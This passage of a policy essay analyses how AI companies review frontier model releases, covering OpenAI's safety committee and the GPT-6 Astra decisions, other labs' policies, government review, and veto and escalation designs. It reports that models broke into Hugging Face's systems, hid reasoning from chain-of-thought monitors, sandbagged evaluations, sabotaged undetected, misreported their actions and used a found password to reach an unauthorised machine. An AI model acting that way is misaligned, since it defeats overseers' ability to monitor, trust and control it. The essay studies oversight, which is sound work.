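The committee is also harder for the chief executive to sideline. Altman can decline to reappoint a member of the advisory group after a year, but he does not appoint the committee on his own. OpenAI has also made promises about the committee to two states. Under the terms published in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025), it must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

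According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, another promise requires directors of the for-profit corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security, and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. That would rule out much of what worried the chief executive in the earlier example. But releasing a model is both a safety decision and a business decision, and the promise may have little effect if directors treat a release mainly as a business decision.

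The public doesn't know whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had halted a release or required changes, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but he thought the commitments might have no effect in practice.

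Staff matter because the committee learns about major releases from the managers it is supposed to check. It helps that Kolter can attend the for-profit board's meetings and see the safety information the board receives, but that information also comes from managers.

Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, knows how to question such briefings. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded an alignment research nonprofit, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, his arrival should raise the chance that the committee can form its own view. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the staff know whether a model is safe nine times in ten. If the committee can judge for itself only one time in ten, the staff's proposal decides 81% of cases. If Christiano raises that to four in ten, the figure falls to 54%.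 One well-informed member could therefore change the committee's influence without any change to its formal powers.

The appointment also helps OpenAI meet Delaware's requirement that, within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the for-profit board. Christiano will attend that board's meetings only as a non-voting observer. He has kept his government post, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all model evaluations there and all matters involving OpenAI. The committee has therefore gained an expert evaluator, while the government body that tests models from OpenAI and other companies has lost his help with that testing.

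### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In hacking, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help counts as "Critical." OpenAI's strictest rule is to halt further development of a "Critical" model until the company has specified safeguards that would be adequate. This rule had its first real test in August 2026.

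On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that by 1 September the company was sure Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The same post declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

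OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls but delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

Whether this was the halt the framework requires depends on when OpenAI had "specified" safeguards for the Critical level. The April 2025 framework contained none. OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The people assessing Astra therefore had no published standard for the Critical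 level, and had to work out how much protection was enough while the model was delayed.

OpenAI did not necessarily set a low bar for releasing Astra. New monitoring software checked the model's internal activity for signs of trouble and was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, which required about 20% more computing. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Measures this burdensome are decent evidence that the test results changed what the company did.

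Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling those notes and less likely to put incriminating information in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

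The Preparedness Framework also requires that if a High or Critical model turns out to be able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, the argument that those safeguards are sufficient must still hold. OpenAI answered that the failures came largely from tests in which people had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that in other tests the model had broken safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This argument is reasonable, but two competent reviewers could easily disagree on it, much like the two in the example who distrusted the repaired classifier.

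OpenAI's announcements don't mention any internal disagreement or name who made the decision. Its most specific statement is "We believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk." Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have made that assessment, the chief executive or a delegate should have made the decision, and managers should have briefed the board's committee. The committee may well have cleared the release, but an outsider can infer that only from the rules, and the Deployment Safety Board's history shows that companies don't always follow their own rules.

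A review before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring wasn't running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. A team that underestimates a model is also unlikely to ask for a special review of it.

OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that can block internal use of Astra models, followed by a period of restricted use before most staff get access. OpenAI also paused any work with Astra models that did not yet meet the new safeguards. A test that stops a model automatically can be a stronger safeguard than a group that can only recommend stopping it, provided nobody can quietly waive the result.

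### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI abandoned the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the new version was less prone to give up when a task became hard. But internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Astra sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

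Jain is the only official the reports quote on why OpenAI scrapped the release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes her as saying that the company had "an extremely high bar" for the safety and alignment of what it ships to users. She may have made the decision, recommended it, or only explained it.

It is unclear whether the decision belonged to either the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. The advisory group's formal task is to assess severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. Jain's reasons were that the model exceeded its authorisation and did not report its work clearly. In a model with strong hacking abilities, those faults could contribute to severe harm, so the group may have considered them. They are also ordinary reasons not to ship a product, because a programming assistant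 that misreports what it has done to a customer's files is defective whatever a safety framework requires.

This suggests that line managers can sometimes be a more effective check than a review body. The head of safety systems runs a department, sees test results early, and can argue against a launch before anyone writes a formal recommendation. If that is what happened, the proposal may never have reached the reviewers, which would explain why they had no public role. But a manager's influence depends on the chief executive's confidence, and no rule requires the next chief executive to listen to the next head of safety in the same way.

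OpenAI gave detailed reasons for two of the most important release decisions of 2026, one to go ahead and one to stop, but did not say who decided. The reasons are useful because other researchers can check them. But anyone judging the review process needs to know whether the advisers agreed, and knowing who decided would show that.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other large developers also leave the decision with managers. The table compares OpenAI's rules with the policies of four competitors as they stood at the end of 2025. Anthropic and Microsoft have since issued new versions, so details may have changed.

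| Company | Who advises | How advisers agree | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chair settles disagreements | Chief executive or a delegate | Board; its safety committee can seek or impose a delay | Test results, reasons for the decision, and safeguards for the most capable models |
| Anthropic | Experts inside and outside the company | No stated rule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust only through its choice of directors | Summaries of the reports on capabilities and safeguards |
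| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | No stated rule | An internal governance body | Not specified | Model cards |
| Microsoft | Staff who prepare a recommendation | No stated rule | Executive officers or their delegates | Board oversight in general terms | Capabilities, evaluations and risk rating |
| Meta | Reviewers from several disciplines | No stated rule | A leadership team | Not specified | Model cards and research papers |

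OpenAI's rules are the easiest in the table to criticise, partly because they are the most explicit. None of the other four policies specifies how advisers should reach a common view, so a recommendation could come from a vote, a consensus or one person's summary of a meeting. Google DeepMind comes closest to letting a committee decide, because once a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, an internal body must accept its safety case before general release. But the body's members work for the company, and the company's senior managers choose them.

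Anthropic's arrangement is the most unusual. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, has the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, had to tell the board and the trust about a decision to deploy before going ahead. This gave the trust a right to information about a release, but the company did not need the trust's consent or have to wait for its opinion.

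The trust influences releases mainly through its power to elect directors. Trustees who thought the company was releasing models recklessly could elect different directors, who could replace the chief executive. This could influence every later release, and a chief executive who knows they could be replaced may be more careful from the start. But it would do little to stop a launch planned for the following week. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, so those powers are less secure when investors are unhappy with the trust.

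### What voluntary review means when the government has other powers

The US government has also begun to review models before release. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily give federal officials access to a new model for up to thirty days beforehand. Altman confirmed that OpenAI had done this with Astra, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. When he spoke, the White House had not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders could not tell what officials test, what they do if they find a problem, or what would satisfy them.

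This power is formally weak, because officials can access the model and comment on it, but the company still decides whether to release it. Thirty days of access need not delay the release by thirty days, since officials can test the model while the company finishes its own work. For Astra, officials could have had the full thirty days only if they had started by 4 August, before OpenAI announced that the model might be at the Critical level.

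Two other episodes in 2026 show why it was natural for Altman to say "of course." Each customer needed government approval to use GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra. An export-control order also shut down Anthropic's models for nineteen days, which showed that the government could take away products a company was already selling. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary review has to consider both.

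A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a review would delay a new model by ten days, and the model would earn an extra $20 million a day, so that taking part costs $200 million. The company's existing models earn $100 million a day, so losing them for nineteen days would cost $1.9 billion. Taking part is the cheaper choice if refusing would raise the chance of such a shutdown by more than:

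200 / 1,900 ≈ 10.5%

Even without a threat from the government, a company can feel pressure to comply if it thinks officials it has refused might be a little less patient the next time something goes wrong. The same applies to requests made during the review. If officials suggest another week of tests, the company is legally free to refuse, but it will weigh the delay against the risk of an order. In practice, a review with no formal power can then work like a power to delay release, or even like a requirement for government approval.

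The figures are invented, and the calculation would change if companies expected courts to strike down such an order quickly, or if officials were reluctant to shut down a product that many businesses rely on. A company might also welcome the review because government testers may know about threats that its own staff don't, and because it would help after an accident to have shown the model to officials first.

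This kind of influence is hard to hold to account, whatever the motive. A regulator that refuses a drug has to apply a legal standard, and the company can appeal. An official who remarks in a meeting that the government would be more comfortable with a later release date hasn't made a formal decision that the company could appeal. The company can't easily show that the request was unreasonable, and the public can't tell whether the official was worried about cyberattacks or something unrelated to safety, or whether the official asked for too little.

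Federal testing could strengthen or weaken the influence of the company's own reviewers. Their advice may carry more weight if the chief executive expects federal testers to find the same problems a week later. But managers may also come to treat the internal recommendation as mere preparation for the government's test. That would be unfortunate if the internal reviewers have had much longer with the model, as seems likely.

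### Proposals for a stronger outside check

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. It could fill one of the gaps that Astra exposed, because someone other than the developer would define in advance what counts as adequate protection for a very dangerous model. Its power would depend on what happened to a company that failed to meet the standard. If the company only had to publish the failure, its chief executive would still decide whether to release the model, but if customers, insurers or the law required a pass, the standards body could hold up the release without voting on it.

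Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a government agency with the power to block a release. As under drug law, the company that wants to sell the product would not be the one deciding whether it can be released. Whether the agency would have a binding veto depends on who could overrule its refusals. If a minister or the president could, the agency's approval would be required but subject to override, and companies would have good reason to lobby that official.

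The White House accord of September 2026 relies on the companies themselves, which promised to set up board committees. A board committee has some advantages over a staff advisory group, since its members don't report to the chief executive and their board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's experience suggests asking whether each new committee can delay a release itself or must persuade the full board, whether its members also sit on the board of the commercial business, and whether it has staff who can check what managers tell it. It would also help if the companies published how often their committees intervened, which OpenAI's committee keeps confidential.

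## Whether reviewers should hold a veto, and what gives advice force without one

Amodei's proposed agency could block a release, whereas the White House accord leaves that decision with the companies. A company faces a smaller version of the same choice when it sets up its own review body. The argument for giving the reviewers a veto has three premises:

1. The people who decide on a release gain from it.
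2. People who gain from a release discount advice against it.
3. Only a power to block the release survives that pressure.

Most people accept that executives gain from releases and disagree mainly about whether a veto would withstand the resulting pressure any better than advice would.

### What the chief executive stands to gain and lose

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that financial and political incentives push AI companies and officials to go faster. Austin quotes Sam Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". This view is not outrageous, since people accept a similar trade when they build roads, but OpenAI collects much of the revenue from a release while strangers may suffer much of the harm.

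Suppose testers find a possible fault in a model shortly before launch. Checking it would delay the launch by three days, at a cost to the company of $20 million a day. If the fault is real and the company launches anyway, the company loses $300 million and other people lose $1.7 billion. A chief executive who counts only the company's money should wait if the chance of a real fault is above:

60 / 300 = 20%

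If everyone's losses are counted, waiting is worthwhile above 60 / 2,000, or 3%. (Customers also lose something by waiting, which would raise this threshold a little.) Between 3% and 20%, a chief executive who fully believes the reviewers still has a financial reason to launch.

Reputation and liability narrow this gap. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recalls that Alphabet's shares fell 9%, wiping out $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Investors can evidently punish a company for rushing a product, but they were reacting to visible mistakes, and a model can perform very well and still endanger outsiders. If courts made the company in the example pay for half of other people's losses, it should wait at any risk above 60 / 1,150, or about 5%.

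Liability works less well for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay out more than it has. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind their risk assessments. That would give a second company a reason to care about the test results, but insurers also cap their payouts.

### Whether executives discount bad news

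Schuett points out that pausing a release is expensive, which gives the people involved strong incentives to find their safeguards adequate. Researchers who want to launch may also play down worrying results without realising it. This is a prediction from incentives rather than a measurement, and OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample. It is also reasonable for a chief executive to discount reviewers' advice somewhat if they always want a slightly longer delay than the evidence supports.

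The argument for a veto does not depend on this premise, though. In the example, a chief executive who agreed with the reviewers that the chance of a fault was 15% would still launch. Better communication would not help, because they already agree about the facts. Somebody has to give weight to other people's losses, and a veto is one way to make that happen.

### Whether a veto survives the pressure

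A chief executive who grants reviewers a veto months before a launch gives up a decision before there is any temptation to make it badly. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) takes its title from a similar act in the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Nossel draws on her experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require.

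Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on the same board, want AI companies to set up independent bodies with the power to make some binding decisions. They endorse Nossel's earlier criticism that the "constitution" Anthropic published for its model Claude has no enforcement mechanism. These bodies would publish reasoned opinions on whether the company was living up to its stated values, and the company would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice. Yoshino and Lemos do not specify whether the binding decisions should cover model launches.

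In October, the Oversight Board addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Its members may well be right, but they have an interest in this debate because they are recommending the kind of institution they belong to. The Board has also sought work with AI companies, though Meta has not moved forward with the idea, according to Quartz (2026).

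The most detailed proposal, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), would give a board more than a veto over a company's internal use of a very capable model. Before the company's own staff started to use the model, a team of employees would test it, restrict access to it and write a report. A separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether the company could use the model and, if so, who could use it and for what. The board could ask for more outside assessment, audit who had access and get regular updates on what the model could do. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts, with government officials as a possible alternative once a model matters to national security.

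This board would have the final say, so nobody would have to persuade a chief executive. It would also act before months of internal use rather than after. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) similarly proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority, in its case for a hypothetical single project to build AI with general human-level abilities. Both boards exist only on paper, so they are evidence of what a company could set up but not of how well it would work.

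One danger of a veto is that the people bound by it will choose agreeable reviewers to hold it. Suppose independent advisers without a veto would object to 80% of dangerous models and the chief executive would accept 60% of their objections, so that 48% of dangerous models were stopped. Agreeable reviewers might object to only 40% of dangerous models, and even with a veto they could stop no more than those. These figures are invented, but a veto is not worth having if it halves the reviewers' willingness to object.

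Staff may also tell reviewers less if the reviewers hold a veto. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or misrepresent information, or hide the important part in a long document. Advisory boards face this problem too, but a veto increases the temptation because one worrying finding could stop a launch. However, reviewers with a veto can refuse to approve anything until they have seen the test logs, provided they know the logs exist.

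Reviewers with formal power still face pressure. OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss Altman, but pressure from investors and employees brought him back within days. Stix and colleagues cite that episode as a reason to ask who can disband or overrule an outside board. A company might accept a blocked launch more easily, since it is less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, but investors and employees could probably get that decision reversed too.

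If a body outside the company holds the veto, the company's rivals may also influence it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a body to test models before release, and Demis Hassabis expects most of its funding to come from the industry. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, the head of the smaller AI company Cohere accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If the largest developers paid for the tests and helped to write them, the tests could keep competitors out of the market as well as block dangerous models.

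So the third premise is too strong, because commercial pressure does not defeat all advice and would defeat some vetoes. Schuett and colleagues think that boards with legally binding decisions are likely to be more effective, which is plausible if the company cannot choose the members or control what they see. The case for a veto is strongest when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, which gives a chief executive the least reason to wait, and when the company could not undo a mistaken release, as when it lets anyone download the model.

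### The case for one person deciding

If reviewers can block a release, it becomes less clear whom to blame when something goes wrong. The chief executive can say that the reviewers approved it, and the reviewers can say that the staff report misled them. A veto also gives reviewers lopsided incentives, because people will remember an accident the reviewers allowed, but hardly anyone will blame them for delaying a useful model by three months.

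Review can also slow a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks an internal audit team, which checks a company's risk management and reports to its directors, would plausibly have found flaws in that work and might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks the delay would have been good for society and perhaps for OpenAI. But waiting can be less safe if the new model resists misuse better than the one already on sale, because people keep using the older model in the meantime.

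An advisory group can also include people nobody would trust with a veto, such as the engineers who built the model or a biologist with only two days to spare. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, as an opinion article in Fortune (2026) notes, so a group that excludes everyone with a conflict of interest may not know enough. Outside boards have usually been part-time. Axon's former ethics board officially met only twice a year, with informal contact in between, according to Schuett and colleagues. That may be enough for general advice, but a board that had to approve every launch would need members who could free up a week at short notice.

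These are good reasons to leave the decision with the chief executive, but holding one person accountable works only if others can later find out what that person knew. If the reviewers gave their warning only in a meeting without minutes, a chief executive can say after an accident that nobody raised the problem, and nobody can show otherwise. Anyone who defends advisory review because it keeps one person responsible should therefore want a full record of the advice.

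### Getting the model to the reviewers in time

A review needs a trigger that the product team does not control. Stix and colleagues use "tripwires", capability levels set in advance that make a review compulsory once tests show a model has reached them. Another department would have to run the tests, because the product team could otherwise avoid a review by not testing. For government reviews, an article in Tech Policy Press suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review, while officials keep the detailed tests secret.

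A team can avoid triggering a review by stopping just short of the threshold, by dividing one large change into several small ones, or by calling a launch a test. A threshold based on computing power also goes out of date as developers learn to do more with the same amount of it. The evidence about what makes a good trigger comes mostly from failures, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. Meta likewise changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without asking its Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The board's binding power over individual posts didn't help, because this was a general change of policy.

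The review should also come before anyone promises customers a date. Until then a delay does little harm, and the chief executive can accept advice without breaking a promise. The obvious way around this rule is to set a date that everyone in the company knows but nobody has announced. A company could make that harder by requiring the reviewers' signature before sales staff can discuss a model with customers.

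Meta is an example of what happens otherwise. On 9 September 2026 it announced that it had begun testing Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries. It hoped the notes would eventually replace its professional fact-checkers there. The Oversight Board objected in a statement dated the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*. Meta knew the board's general view from earlier warnings about the notes, but the test was already running when the board made this objection. The board could still influence the decision to end fact-checking, because Meta had given no date for it.

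Once the model has reached the reviewers, they need the evidence as well as the staff's report. With the raw logs, access to the model and a budget for their own tests, they can find things the report left out. A company can technically comply with a rule requiring it to share evidence by delivering 4,000 pages the night before the meeting, too late for reviewers to read them. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to check several sources against each other, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative.

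*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors need deep, secure access to a company's non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. By its account, even the best current outside assessments of AI companies lack features standard in more established industries, including extensive use of non-public information. Other industries' insistence on access is decent evidence that it matters, though more access also means more people could leak a company's secrets.

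### Reviewers who can afford to object

Reviewers find it easier to object if the person they may annoy cannot replace them. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, removal only for cause, and funding that the company cannot take back. If a body has five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each year, a new chief executive who controlled every appointment would still need three years to replace a majority. Schuett and colleagues add that nobody should be able to remove a member for the substance of a decision.

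The company can still apply pressure through money. Schuett and colleagues put the Oversight Board's annual budget at $20 million, the cost of one day's delay in the earlier example, so a large developer can afford an independent board. But Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the board, according to an article in Just Security. In May 2026 Quartz reported that only half of the smaller portion of the board's money for 2028 had arrived, while talks about its future continued. Board members almost certainly know this, though it does not show that Meta has influenced any decision.

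Employees need protection even more than outsiders do. A Lawfare article argues that oversight committees have proved ineffective when they operate only at board level, and that companies should also protect their internal safety staff from removal and change their incentives. In government, agency leaders often sideline their own civil liberties offices, according to a Just Security article on AI in national security. Neither article measures how much protection would help. Independent appointers can also choose badly, and a self-selecting group may keep choosing people who agree with it.

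A safe default protects reviewers in a different way, because the company has to wait if they are undecided. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require a positive case for safety at each checkpoint before work could continue. Under that rule, the Challenger engineers would not have had to prove that the shuttle would fail. Managers can evade the rule by declaring an open question closed, or by calling a launch to 50,000 people a "limited preview". Reviewers can abuse it by never answering, so it needs a deadline after which the question goes to someone else.

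Recorded dissent is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt. Each reviewer writes down a view before the meeting, and anyone who still disagrees afterwards adds a paragraph to the recommendation. This paragraph is most useful when it states which result would change the reviewer's mind, because the company can then seek that result. People usually evade the rule by settling everything in private beforehand or persuading the dissenter to accept softer wording. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that keeping a record makes members prepare better but can also discourage disagreement, particularly among newer members. To make disagreement easier, a company could record the final objections in full but not who said what in the discussion.

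### When the chief executive disagrees

A comply-or-explain rule makes the chief executive either follow the recommendation or write down why not. Writing the reasons takes an hour, which is minor compared with a delay, but the executive has to find a reason that will hold up when read later, and sometimes there isn't one. A vague answer technically complies, so a better rule would require the executive to answer each objection separately and before the launch.

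Meta's dealings with its Oversight Board are the best public test of a duty to respond. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by December 2025, but it is less clear how much those answers changed what Meta does. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes Meta as having "implemented" 75% of the recommendations, although Yoshino and Lemos's similar figure includes partial adoption. Engadget's *Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reports that Meta had made few changes on labels for AI-generated posts and had not agreed to many of the board's recommendations in other recent cases. Meta also has 60 days to respond, which would be far too long for a model due to launch within days.

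A duty to explain has more force if the explanation goes to someone who can stop the release. With escalation, the reviewers' objection and the executive's reply both go to a committee of directors, who can order a delay. Escalation should be automatic, because if a reviewer has to request it, the request becomes a personal challenge to the chief executive, and few employees will do that often.

Managers can defeat escalation by summarising the dispute themselves or by sending it an hour before the launch. Schuett wants internal auditors to report directly to the board because executives may tell directors what they think the directors want to hear. He adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors too, so the board also needs outside sources. Under the White House accord, an independent board committee similarly oversees the reports of internal and external auditors.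 According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it includes no penalties. There is little evidence that escalation works at AI companies, partly because OpenAI's committee keeps its interventions confidential.

Later publication lets outsiders check all the other features. If a company released the recommendation, the dissents and the executive's reasons six months after each launch, researchers could count how often executives overruled their reviewers and see who turned out to be right. Everyone involved would also know in advance to expect this scrutiny. According to Just Security, the Oversight Board's implementation committee publishes its own assessment of how Meta responds, so the public does not have to rely on Meta's version.

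Companies can redact the most informative parts and cite security, sometimes with good reason. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a partial remedy in California's approach, which relies on companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and lets government bodies verify those disclosures. An official could then check whether a redacted page contains instructions for an attack.

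### Three days before launch

Suppose a company is three days from launching a model that carries out tasks on customers' computer networks. In two of 40 test runs, the model used a password it had found to enter a machine that was not part of its task. The engineers think they mistakenly listed the machine as permitted when they set up the test. Correcting and rerunning the test would take six days.

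Four of the five reviewers accept the engineers' explanation and put the chance of a real fault at 2%. The fifth, a security specialist who has seen this behaviour before, puts it at 15%. The costs are the same as in the earlier example, so waiting is again justified above a 20% chance of a fault if only the company's losses count, and above 3% if everyone's do. The average of the five estimates is 4.6%.

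Under bare advice, the chair writes that the group recommends release with close monitoring. The chief executive may see the two test runs mentioned in the staff report but does not learn that anyone was worried about them. Even a chief executive who knew this and trusted the specialist completely would have a financial reason to launch. The specialist can send a private message or resign. If the model breaks into a customer's network a month later, the file will contain only the group's one-sentence recommendation to release it.

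The second design is advice with reasons and escalation. A comply-or-explain rule that covered only the group's recommendation would do nothing here, because launching would comply with it. The rule therefore has to cover any unresolved test result or recorded dissent. The specialist writes that a clean rerun would settle the matter. In reply, the chief executive has to explain why the engineers must be right, and so asks them for the list of permitted machines. If the machine is on the list, the specialist may withdraw the objection that afternoon. If it isn't, the engineers' explanation no longer holds, and there are still two days to go.

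If the list is ambiguous, both documents go to the directors' committee. Its members know less about passwords than anyone else involved, but they can call the specialist, and they have less reason to consider only the company's losses. They may still approve the launch, particularly if they trust the chief executive and are short of time, but they will have read the objection first and given their approval in writing.

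The effect of a veto depends on how many reviewers must agree to use it. If blocking takes a majority, the four outvote the specialist and the launch goes ahead much as it would if reviewers could only advise. If any one reviewer can block, the specialist stops the launch until the rerun is finished. The delay costs the company $60 million, and for three days several senior people try to change the specialist's mind. If the rerun finds nothing, the chief executive will remember that when the specialist's term ends.

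| Design | Who knows about the doubt | Who can stop the launch | What remains on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | The reviewers, and the chief executive if someone mentions it | The chief executive | The group's recommendation |
| Advice with reasons and escalation | The reviewers, the chief executive and the directors' committee | The chief executive or the committee | The dissent, the chief executive's reasons and the committee's decision |
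| Veto by majority | The reviewers, and the chief executive if the vote is reported | The chief executive, or three reviewers together | The vote |
| Veto by any one reviewer | The reviewers and the chief executive | The chief executive or any reviewer | The refusal, with reasons only if the rules require them |

Letting any one reviewer block gives the most protection in this case, but it would also stop many safe models. If each of five reviewers mistakenly objected to 5% of safe models, independently of the others, about 23% of safe models (1 − 0.95⁵) would draw at least one objection. A company that launches five safe models a year would have about one such false alarm a year. With escalation, the same false alarms would go to the committee, which could clear some of them in a day.
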